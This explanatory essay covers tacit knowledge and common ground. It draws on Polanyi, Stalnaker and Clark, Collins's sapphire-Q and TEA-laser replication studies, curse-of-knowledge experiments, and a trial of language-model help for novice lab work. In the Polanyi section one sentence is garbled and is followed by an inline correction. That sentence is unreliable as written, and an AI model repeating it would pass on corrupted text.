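# Tacit background knowledge in explanation and knowledge elicitation

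## Tacit knowledge, shared background and what it means to elicit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone uses but has not put into words. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and engineers have studied it, often because it hindered their work. A person who explains something states only a small part of what the listener needs and relies on the listener to supply the rest. Nobody notices the omission if the listener can do this, but otherwise the explanation fails, and often neither person can say why. The same problem arises when someone tries to elicit knowledge from an expert or a machine whose background differs from their own.

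Anyone who has made a paper fan will find this instruction adequate: "Fold the sheet back and forth in narrow strips, then pinch one end." But it omits the width of the strips and the edge to start from. The reader has to know that "back and forth" means each fold reverses the one before, since folding in the same direction every time produces a flat roll. The instruction also leaves out that the folds must be parallel, the creases need pressing, and the unpinched end has to spread. Finally, it omits the fan's purpose, which the maker uses to judge whether the fan is good enough.

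Moriarty, in *Explanation in instructional communication* (1983), retells a story by the writer John Holt about a fifth-grade art class. The teacher held up a paper fan and asked who could make one, and every child quickly did. She then slowly read out a set of written instructions designed for fifth graders, and afterward not one child could make a fan. The story is an anecdote, with no head count or comparison class, but the children had just shown that they had the skill, so their difficulty was in connecting the words to it. A message's background knowledge is what a listener must already know or be able to do for the message to have its intended effect. Here it included a way of matching phrases to folds.

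### Three readings of "tacit"

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, calls this a manifesto and draws from it a definition of the tacit as whatever is not "tellable", under a suitable understanding of that word. What counts as tacit therefore depends heavily on how one understands "tellable".

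Polanyi's favourite example was the bicycle. A cyclist who can stay upright must in some sense know how to coordinate the muscular movements involved, yet may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of what those movements are. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing focal knowing, in which one attends to a thing, from subsidiary knowing, in which one relies on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Polanyi thought that the two kinds of knowing exclude each other, so nobody can inspect a movement and rely on it in the ordinary way at the same time. If he is right, skilled people describe their skills badly for a reason that has little to do with how articulate they are.

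"Cannot tell" covers at least three situations. In the mildest, the knowledge has just not been said. For example, someone who makes fans would explain about reversing the folds if anyone asked.

In other cases people have not noticed what they know. Polanyi describes experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. Subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when questioned. Polanyi notes that people could readily observe the signals once somebody identified them, so the difficulty was not in putting them into words. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out the signals themselves and avoided the shocks deliberately. Motion studies similarly identify unnoticed parts of manual skills. An experiment by Hefferline and colleagues is harder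 to classify. People learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so they could not have reported it, though the experimenters' amplifiers registered it.

On the strongest reading, tacit knowledge is knowledge that no words could convey, and Polanyi wrote that he intended this sense. He argued that a teacher who describes a skill always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an "intelligent effort", and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. He went further and held that every explicit statement has a tacit component, because someone has to understand how it bears on experience. This leads to a regress for anyone who hopes to write all knowledge down as rules.

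The evidence for unnoticed knowledge seems to me-free inspection much firmer than the argument for unsayable knowledge.

*(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The evidence for unnoticed knowledge is much firmer than the argument for unsayable knowledge.")*

A pupil must always contribute something, but a better description might make that contribution very small, and Polanyi himself allowed that analysis reduces the tacit part. His stronger point was that people who learn the fragments of a skill still have to discover how to combine them. Often nobody knows whether a given piece of knowledge can be put into words until someone has tried hard to do it. It is therefore safer to call knowledge tacit whenever its owner uses it without having put it into words, and to leave open whether anyone could. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into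 kinds according to why it stays unsaid.

### Common ground

A speaker can safely omit what the listener already knows, provided each knows that the other knows it. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes presupposing something as taking it for granted as background that the others in the conversation also take for granted. This mutual background is the common ground, and a fact does not become part of it merely because two people both know it.

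The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses two scenarios to show the difference between common ground and knowledge that two people merely both have. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she addresses one email to both men, and her visit becomes common ground between them.

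The difference can cause an ordinary question to be misunderstood. Clark and Marshall showed this with an invented case in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy, and they discuss it. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees both the correction and his circle, but she realises that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen them. If she now asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though both know the right film and Ann knows that Bob knows it. Clark and Marshall then built versions with more layers of knowledge about knowledge, and in each the question could still be misunderstood.

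Stalnaker's definition of common belief therefore has no last layer. If E(p) means "everyone in the group believes p", then shared belief is E(p), while common belief requires E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and so on. Nobody can check such a list in the second or two it takes to ask a question. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* (2025), the psychologist Herbert Clark counts 30 separate beliefs in the first four layers for two people, and over 11,000 for ten. One solution, which Clark takes from the philosopher David Lewis, is to replace the list with a public basis. This is an event that both people have information about, and that indicates to each of them that p is true and that the other has the same information. Betty's joint email is such a basis, and so is Stalnaker's example of a power cut in a room where two people are sitting together.

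For explanation, the more useful part of Stalnaker's analysis concerns error. A speaker presupposes what she *believes* to be common belief, and she may be wrong. Her presuppositions can differ from her listener's, but only if she or her listener has a false belief. She may not notice the mistake, and psychologists have found that people who know something tend to overestimate how much others know, a tendency called the curse of knowledge.

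Clark distinguishes common ground based on experiences two people have had together from common ground based on membership of the same community. Two doctors who have never met can use "myocardial infarction" without explaining it. Writers and broadcasters get no feedback and have to guess which communities their audience belongs to. Chatbots make the guess even harder. Clark suggests that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether he can talk to one about quarks as he would to a colleague. Current models have the vocabulary, but the physicist cannot infer from a shared training or profession what else he may take for granted.

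### Inferential distance

Sometimes a listener lacks several ideas, each of which depends on the one before. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named this gap "inferential distance", the number of steps from what the listener already accepts to the claim.

Yudkowsky argues that explainers go one step back when they need to go back two or more. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist will find this persuasive, having learned from the history of science how much simplicity counts. Someone without that education understands every word but hears only a mildly interesting point. The biologist then thinks the listener is dismissing a decisive argument, while the listener thinks the biologist is infatuated with a weak one.

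He also suggested an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everybody had the same general background and an explainer rarely had to introduce more than one new concept. Minds adapted to those conditions would expect short distances. The essay presents no data for this conjecture, but the observation doesn't depend on it. Polanyi's account already predicts that people stop noticing whatever they rely on, and Moriarty quotes a blunter version from the sociologist Gwynn Nettler, that we are least likely to explain what we take for granted.

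The metaphor of distance has limits too, because steps have no standard size and not every missing background is a chain of premises. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a passage that, as reproduced in Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." The subject is washing clothes. According to the study site InThinking, 18 people learned the topic before they heard the passage, 17 learned it afterwards and 17 never did. Those who knew the topic in advance followed the passage better and recalled more of it; learning it afterwards helped little. Presumably all of them already knew about laundry. They needed a cue to which part of that knowledge to use, and they needed it before they heard the passage.

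### Explaining and eliciting

Elicitation is any procedure for getting knowledge out of a person or system in a form that someone else can use. The European Food Safety Authority's glossary entry *expert knowledge elicitation* describes a narrower case, a structured way to obtain information from people with specialised expertise. Unlike explanation, where the person who knows chooses the message, elicitation requires the person who does not know to choose the questions.

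Explainers who misjudge their listeners leave out the wrong things. People can also know too little about a subject to ask questions about it. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, noticed this at a seminar on computer techniques meant for beginners. The beginners asked few questions, while the experienced programmers asked so many that they took over the discussion.

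Miyake and Norman tested this on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. Everyone then worked through an easy or a hard manual for a different editor, called NED. They spoke all their questions and thoughts aloud, but the experimenter never answered. On the easy manual, the novices asked 20.9 questions on average and the trained students 6.5. On the hard manual, the novices asked 16.2 and the trained students 19.1. This reversal is small beside standard deviations of about ten, and it reached statistical significance only after an adjustment for how talkative each student was. The firmer result is the interaction, in which training sharply reduced the number of questions on the easy manual but not on the hard one. The novices still asked many questions about the hard manual, but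 they may have lacked good ones. The study's coding scheme includes "Is NED a person?" as an example of a question.

In *Question asking*, Van der Meij examined both the number and the kind of questions fifth graders asked while working out the meanings of words. When they had to produce their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. A global question, such as "what does this mean?", leaves the expert to guess what the asker is missing. Missing background can therefore hurt elicitation in both the question and the answer, since the answer is itself an explanation with the usual omissions.

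Practitioners have therefore looked for alternatives to asking experts directly what they know. Hoffman, Shadbolt, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, sort the techniques into analysis of the tasks experts usually perform, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking about it. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* gives the reason for indirect methods: tasks that people perform frequently become automatic, and then they cannot easily express what they know. An interview may be enough for knowledge that is merely unsaid, but knowledge that people don't notice they have requires another method. Polanyi mentions a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness who could not describe a face could pick the nearest matches. Even that gave only a rough likeness.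 The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of the man walking.

Three questions are useful in any case where one party passes knowledge to another, or fails to. What knowledge was missing? How did somebody supply it (in words, by demonstration, through practice or by giving a set of options to choose from)? How could anyone tell that the other party had learned it?

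People tend to neglect the last of these, although ordinary conversation has routines for it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that speakers look for positive evidence that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". An "uh huh" is weak evidence, because it shows only that the listener thinks she has understood. A fuller reply can show how she understood what was said. When a woman in a Marx Brothers film asks Chico where she can get hold of him, he answers that he is ticklish, which shows her that he took "get hold of" literally. For a paper fan, a better test than either is to hand the learner a sheet of paper and see what she makes, provided the teacher can recognise a fan.

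## The sapphire measurement that could not be repeated from published papers

For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that their small sapphire crystals vibrated far longer than anyone else's. The group, led by Vladimir Braginsky, described its methods in a book that appeared in English in 1985. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to get the same result and fell short by a factor of about eight. A Glasgow team came close in June 1999, after it and the Moscow group had exchanged visits. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the people involved and watched some of the later runs. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he argued that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay.

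### What the physicists were measuring

A struck bell loses a little energy with every vibration. Its quality factor, or Q, is high if it loses very little. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, define Q as the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost per cycle; their formulas also include the usual factor of 2π. With that factor, the vibration shrinks to about 37% of its original size in a time

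τ = Q / (πf),

where f is the frequency. The Moscow crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The highest Q that the group claimed, 4×10^8, therefore means a decay time of about 53 minutes. The best that anyone else had managed, about 5×10^7, means less than seven. (Collins's article treats Q as a number of seconds, which would make the crystals ring for years. This is a slip, and his argument doesn't depend on it.)

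The number mattered to people designing gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to detect tiny movements of heavy mirrors. Heat also makes the mirrors vibrate. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) states that the size of this thermal noise depends on how much vibrational energy the material loses. In a high-Q mirror, the noise stays close to the mirror's own natural frequencies, away from the signals.

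To measure Q, the experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder, typically 5 to 10 cm long, in a single loop of thread or wire around its middle. A clamp above the crystal grips both ends of the loop. They pump out the air, set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off and track the decay of the vibration with a laser reflected from one end of the crystal. A reading takes about 20 minutes for a good crystal and about a minute for a poor one.

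Most of the difficulty is in the hanging. The middle of the cylinder moves less than the ends, but it still shakes the thread a little, and a thread that resonates at the crystal's frequency will drain energy quickly. Energy also goes into friction at the clamp, between thread and crystal, and inside the thread, as well as into the remaining gas and any damage on the crystal's surface. These losses add up as reciprocals:

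1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(surface) + 1/Q(support) + 1/Q(gas).

If a crystal's own Q is 4×10^8 and a laboratory measures 5×10^7, seven-eighths of the lost energy is escaping by some other route. Very small changes can open such a route. Locke and colleagues measured a Q of 1.0×10^8 with a clean wire 37.5 mm long, but only 2.9×10^7 when the wire was half a millimetre longer.

Nearly every mistake makes the reading too low. An experimenter could hardly drive a crystal at 40,000 vibrations a second by accident, so a high reading is good evidence unless somebody has cheated. This gave the Glasgow team a reliable sign of whether they had learned the method, which few learners have.

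### The visits

Before 1998, outsiders had some reason to doubt the Moscow group's results. Only that group had measured a room-temperature Q above 10^8, and one scientist told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". The group's crystals might also have been special. Its early work on sapphire was for gyroscopes in cruise missiles, and it let others think that it might have crystals developed for the military.

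In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire supposedly capable of a Q of 10^8, and over three weeks the Glasgow team tried it in 20 different suspensions without getting above about 2×10^7. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

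He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. After 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the team measured a Q above 10^8. They got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, which counts against the theory that the Russians just had better crystals. One of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. In a Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials*, Sneddon (2001) reported 2.59×10^8, then the highest value from outside Russia. Mitrofanov and colleagues give the room-temperature record as 3×10^8, a little below the figure Collins quotes. Sapphire never became the mirror material for room-temperature detectors because it expands too much when it warms, but the cooled KAGRA detector in Japan uses it.

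### What Glasgow learned, and what a paper could have told them

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on. *Concealed* knowledge is what people deliberately keep back or what journals have no room to print. *Mismatched salience* arises because a new experiment has countless variables that might matter and the two sides attend to different ones, so the expert doesn't realise what needs saying and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. *Ostensive* knowledge has to be pointed out or demonstrated, because words, diagrams and photographs don't convey it. *Unrecognised* knowledge consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed, though a visitor may copy them anyway. *Uncognizable* knowledge covers abilities that people exercise without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins leaves open whether science will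 one day explain these abilities.

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Collins's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | About 2.5 hours of pumping before every run | About half that for trial runs, with the best vacuum saved for the final one | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of suspension | Similar to those in a full-size detector | As short as possible, so that resonance with the crystal was less likely | Concealed or mismatched salience |
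| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for final runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognised |
| Clamp | Principle already known | Repeated minute adjustments | Mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognised |
| Grease | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognised |
| Patience | Accepted a value that recurred over a morning's runs | Varied the set-up for days before believing a value | Not assigned |

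Much of this would have fitted on one printed page, with a sentence each for the vacuum, the length and the choice of silk. Some of it was already in print. The Moscow book has a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take as schematic. It also mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The Glasgow team could have read both facts without knowing how much weight to give them. Mismatched salience probably best describes most of the table.

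The amount of grease is a better candidate for something print could not convey. Checkhov had two methods of applying it. In one, the experimenter greased a thick silk thread with lard, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it, which left a thin ring of grease on the crystal. The experimenter then rehung the crystal on a fine thread resting in that ring. In the other, Checkhov ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team found that some people's skin worked much better than others', and their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

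All of that is easy to write down, but the right amount of grease is hard to specify. Too much lets the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that he could more or less tell whether the amount was right by looking at the band. But he said this while explaining a Q that had come out slightly low, so he already knew the result, and nobody seems to have tested him on bands whose Q he didn't know. Photographs of good and bad bands might have conveyed part of the skill. The tolerance may also be fairly wide. Locke and colleagues describe only "a thin layer of grease", and it raised Q at all four wire lengths they tried, by between 1.5 and 5.5 times. By 2003, readers presumably knew that lard was a serious treatment, and Willems and Busby could describe it briefly in *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*.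 They polished the wires, greased them with lard, and measured Qs of at least 2×10^8 in two 40 kg sapphires.

The missing information was how much care to take with the clamp. Collins points out that no exact language exists for degrees of care, so the team had to watch how carefully Checkhov worked.

He found no uncognizable knowledge passing between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both already shared the general language of science. The case therefore gives little support to Polanyi's strong claim that some knowledge can never be told.

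### Reporting how hard it was

Donald, Collins's name for the Glasgow team's leader, thought the main thing they had learned was patience. Previously, when several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept that value as the crystal's Q. Checkhov knew from experience that a stable value could still be far too low.

Collins proposes that papers report how long a result took to achieve the first time, how many runs it needed, and how many it still needs. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, while a new sample now takes around seven runs, ranging from about one to 13. Someone who has failed 20 times would read those numbers very differently from a methods section that makes the measurement sound routine. He compares the reader of such a methods section to a person who believes that anyone can learn to ride a bicycle in a minute,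 and who concludes after a few minutes of falling off that bicycles cannot be ridden.

The proposal would take little effort and addresses a real omission, but readers would still not learn from it which variable to change. Collins concedes that such candour would look like weakness under present conventions, and he does not test the proposal.

### The laser that nobody built from an article

Collins had found a similar pattern in the early 1970s. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at much higher gas pressure than earlier ones. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Learning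 from a middleman who had not built the laser himself also failed, and two respondents described going to one who "had all the particulars".

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how long the lead should be. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. The lead's inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, then stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up beside the electrode.

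Experts also stressed things that did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

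The laboratories were competing, and scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. They would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, which let them appear open. This tactic exploits the difficulty newcomers have in knowing what to ask, which Miyake and Norman later studied.

It is unclear how much this shows about the limits of writing, because Collins's accounts of the published articles differ. In 2021, he recalled that the journals had contained very good information. In 1974, he reported that some scientists found the early articles more misleading than helpful, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article never contained enough for anyone else to do the work. The earlier account is closer to the events. If it is right, people failed partly because the authors had not tried to help them succeed. A later article gave scale drawings and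 part numbers, but the laboratory that tried to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded.

Collins later regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret or don't realise that someone else needs it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in its life. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans give handling equipment as a scientific example of somatic knowledge, and judging whether another scientist is skilled and trustworthy as an example of collective knowledge. The capacitor lead and most of the sapphire table are relational. Working the clamp may have a somatic element.

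### Were the visits necessary?

The Glasgow team became convinced that the Russians were right after a few days in Moscow, without having seen a single high-Q measurement. They stayed convinced through months of failure and after learning that they had been working on the wrong crystal. Collins concludes that trust leads to replication, because people who believe a result keep trying to reproduce it. But the visits changed both what the team could do and how long they were willing to keep trying, and we can't separate the two effects in this case. Perhaps with enough persistence they would have found short threads and lard anyway.

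This kind of trust could also lead scientists to accept a false result for years. The team was protected from that here because mistakes lower Q rather than raise it. It was even easier to tell whether a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins contrasts both cases with the first gravitational-wave detectors, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. Repeating the experiment could not settle the argument, because they could not agree on who had repeated it properly.

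There is also evidence that a laboratory could manage without a Russian visitor. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with tungsten wire. Locke and colleagues at the University of Western Australia may have made a separate measurement, since they got only 6×10^7 with tungsten, but they reached 1.4×10^8 with niobium wire and grease. They took their formula for losses through the wire from the Moscow book, which they also cite on the importance of the contact surface, and they tested several materials and lengths. Informal contact is hard to rule out, but it looks as if the book and a lot of systematic trial and error could be enough. Collins accepts that laboratories can reinvent a method, and he claimed only that tacit knowledge explained part of the delay. On that reading, the visits saved time, though nobody can say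 how much.

The standfirst of Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". The editorial accepts the sapphire story, though it makes skin grease the missing secret, when Checkhov used lard just as readily. It questions how long such barriers last. It cites the researchers James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who argue that communications technology is spreading tacit knowledge in the life sciences and making it explicit, and it points to a journal that publishes films of laboratory techniques. Film would certainly have shown the Glasgow group the short suspension, but it might have done less to convey the patience needed over several days of work.

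### Novices with a text assistant

A chatbot is an intermediate case because it works largely through text, as a paper does, but a learner can ask it questions and show it photographs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help gets beginners through real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants then had eight weeks to work through biology tasks without human guidance.

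Only 5.2% of those with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within what chance would produce. But the group with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

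Some secondary findings bear more directly on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. People who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next, and that demonstration may convey some techniques better than text. These interpretations fit what happened with the lasers.

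However, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one basic task without a mentor. Experts had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn its sterile technique, and how to judge the health of cells by eye, from a mentor.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and current ones are considerably stronger. More importantly for the comparison with Glasgow, neither group had a skilled person in the room. The trial measures what a text assistant adds to internet access. It would have needed a third group, with someone like Checkhov at the bench, to measure how much of a skilled person's help the assistant failed to replace.

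## Tapped tunes and tangram figures: how speakers misjudge and build common ground

The Moscow physicists left out details about thread and grease partly because they did not realise anyone needed them. Psychologists have produced the same kind of mistake in the laboratory, where they can compare what speakers expect a listener to understand with what the listener understands.

### The tune in the tapper's head

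For a doctoral dissertation, Newton (1990) asked people to choose a popular tune and tap its rhythm with a finger. The tappers estimated, on average, that a listener had about a 50% chance of recognising the tune, but listeners named only three tunes out of 120, or 2.5%.

Taps show when each note starts but leave out pitch, harmony and words. The first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" becomes seven even taps and a pause, which would fit many songs. But the tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps, so the taps seem to her to contain the song. To predict accurately whether a listener will recognise it, she would have to imagine the taps without the melody, which she can't stop hearing. Newton describes people's behaviour as impoverished compared with their thoughts about it, and people who overlook this will overestimate how easily a partner can interpret what they do.

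Writers have the same trouble with tone. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments suggesting that people believe they communicate better by email than they really do. One experiment came close to removing the writer's intended tone, the equivalent of the tapper's melody. According to *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026), people typed a message and then read it aloud. Those who read it in the tone they intended were still overconfident, while those who had to read it in the opposite tone accurately estimated how well they got through.

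The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the answer is enough by itself to mislead someone. In another experiment that Petrasch and Jucks review, speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud and overestimated how often listeners would get the intended meaning. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning but only listened did not overestimate, which suggests that the error comes from producing the message. However, the psychologist Boaz Keysar found the error in people who only read about a conversation, in which Mark makes an ambiguous remark about a restaurant to his colleague June. Readers who knew that Mark had disliked the place tended to think June would notice his sarcasm, although she had no way of knowing how his meal had gone. Perhaps the results differ because the overhearers heard how the sentence sounded, while Keysar's readers had to imagine a tone of voice.

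In one study of this illusion, speakers recorded a phrase with four possible meanings and estimated whether a listener would pick the right one. Speakers and listeners both overestimated their success, even when one side spoke Chinese and the other was American and did not know the language.

### Paying for what one knows

The name "curse of knowledge" became established through a market experiment in which nobody had to explain anything. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989) asked one group of people to predict several companies' earnings from a report. A second group then traded assets, one for each company, and each asset was worth the first group's average prediction. The traders had the same reports but also knew the actual earnings, which they needed to ignore to price the assets correctly. If the first group predicted $2 a share and the company earned $3, the asset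 was worth $2, and a trader whose knowledge of the actual earnings led them to pay $2.40 lost 40 cents. The traders' prices did lean towards the actual earnings, but competition in the market reduced this bias by about half compared with judgements that people made alone.

So a financial incentive to set aside what one knows isn't enough. Kennedy (1995) similarly found that rewards and penalties did not reduce the bias in accounting decisions.

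Pamela Hinds (1999) tested a case closer to teaching by asking experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take over a complex task. The experts underestimated the time the most. In a follow-up study, she trained people to different levels herself, so that any difference couldn't be due to experts being unusual people to begin with. Those with more expertise again predicted worse. Techniques meant to correct the underestimate didn't help the experts. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate skill might make the best predictors, since they know what the task involves and still remember finding it hard.

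These results concern the average size of the error, which psychologists call calibration. An explainer also needs resolution, the ability to tell which points a novice will find hard. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* examines both in four experiments, in which people studied trivia questions over several rounds and repeatedly estimated how many novices would know each answer. Newton's tappers were badly calibrated. For someone writing instructions, poor resolution may do more damage, because a teacher who underestimates the difficulty of everything can slow down throughout, but one who can't tell which steps are hard will add explanation in the wrong places. In the sapphire case, Checkhov's colleagues would have needed good resolution to guess that the clamp required far more explanation than the vacuum.

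The effect is stronger in some tasks than in others. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) told people about a girl who leaves her violin in one of several boxes and goes out, after which her sister moves it. People who knew where it had gone thought the girl was more likely to look there first than people who didn't know. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) tried to replicate this in a series of experiments and estimated a much smaller effect. Adults can evidently keep track of what someone else has not seen when a story draws attention to it. The large errors occur in tasks like tapping, where nothing prompts the speaker to notice that the listener is missing anything.

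### Phrases that work only as reminders

Writers on the forum LessWrong call a sentence with this defect a *sazen*. Duncan Sabien once asked a colleague for a short description of an approach called naturalism, and the colleague answered, "I totally can, but you'll get the wrong idea." Such a description works as a summary or pointer for people who already have the idea, but someone who starts from the words alone will not arrive at it. Sabien's first example is the sentence "Duncan Sabien is a teacher and a writer." People who know him well will find it accurate, but a stranger could imagine thousands of different people from the same words and would have no reason to suspect that he had pictured the wrong one.

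That makes a sazen harder to spot than jargon, because a reader who meets an unfamiliar word at least knows to look it up. It is also hard for the author to notice, because he checks the sentence against the idea in his own mind, finds that it fits, and concludes that it explains the idea well. The tapper checks her taps against the melody in the same way. The Moscow book's remark about a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal was probably a sazen for its first foreign readers, though anyone who had greased a thread would have recognised a whole procedure in it.

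Sabien accepts that every sentence has this property to some degree, so the concept would be more useful with a test. An obvious one is to give the sentence to somebody who lacks the idea and ask for an example of it or a prediction that depends on it, since a nod or an "uh huh" would be little evidence that they understood.

### Twelve figures and a screen

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied what happens when listeners can talk back, whereas Newton's listeners could not ask for another hint. They seated two students on either side of an opaque screen and gave each an identical set of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. The students could talk as much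 as they liked. After each round the experimenters shuffled the cards, and the pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. The number of times a director spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The students' error rate was 2%.

The table shows how one director's wording for a single figure changed. The right-hand column covers all eight pairs and gives the share of figures they placed using the simplest kind of exchange, in which the director names the figure once and the matcher says something like "okay".

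| Round | One director's name for the figure | Figures placed with the simplest exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | 18% |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" | 55% |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | 75% |
| 4 | "the ice skater" | 80% |
| 5 | "the ice skater" | 88% |
| 6 | "the ice skater" | 84% |

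The director begins by saying what the figure looks like. From the second round on, he uses "the" because both people now know about the skater. The question mark in that round stands for a rising tone, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call a try marker. The director uses it to ask the matcher whether the phrase is clear enough before they go on. By the fourth round he no longer mentions the arms, which had been the awkward part of the comparison.

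This director was unusual in needing only one turn per round for the figure. In a later study, *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair used 54 words and six turns on their first attempt at a figure, 11 words and two turns by the third round, and four words and two turns by the sixth. Many other researchers have found the same decline, and one team that moved the game to the web had 83 pairs in a single sample, compared with eight in the original study.

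People might get quicker with practice, or say less because the remaining cards are easier to tell apart. The last card in each round needs no description at all. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs could separate the effect of having fewer cards left from the effect of shared history. If only the number of cards left mattered, descriptions should get shorter at the same rate within every round. In the first round they shortened by 4.6 words with each successive position, in the second by one word, and in the sixth by only 0.4. By then the pairs had settled on names for the figures and used them however many cards were left.

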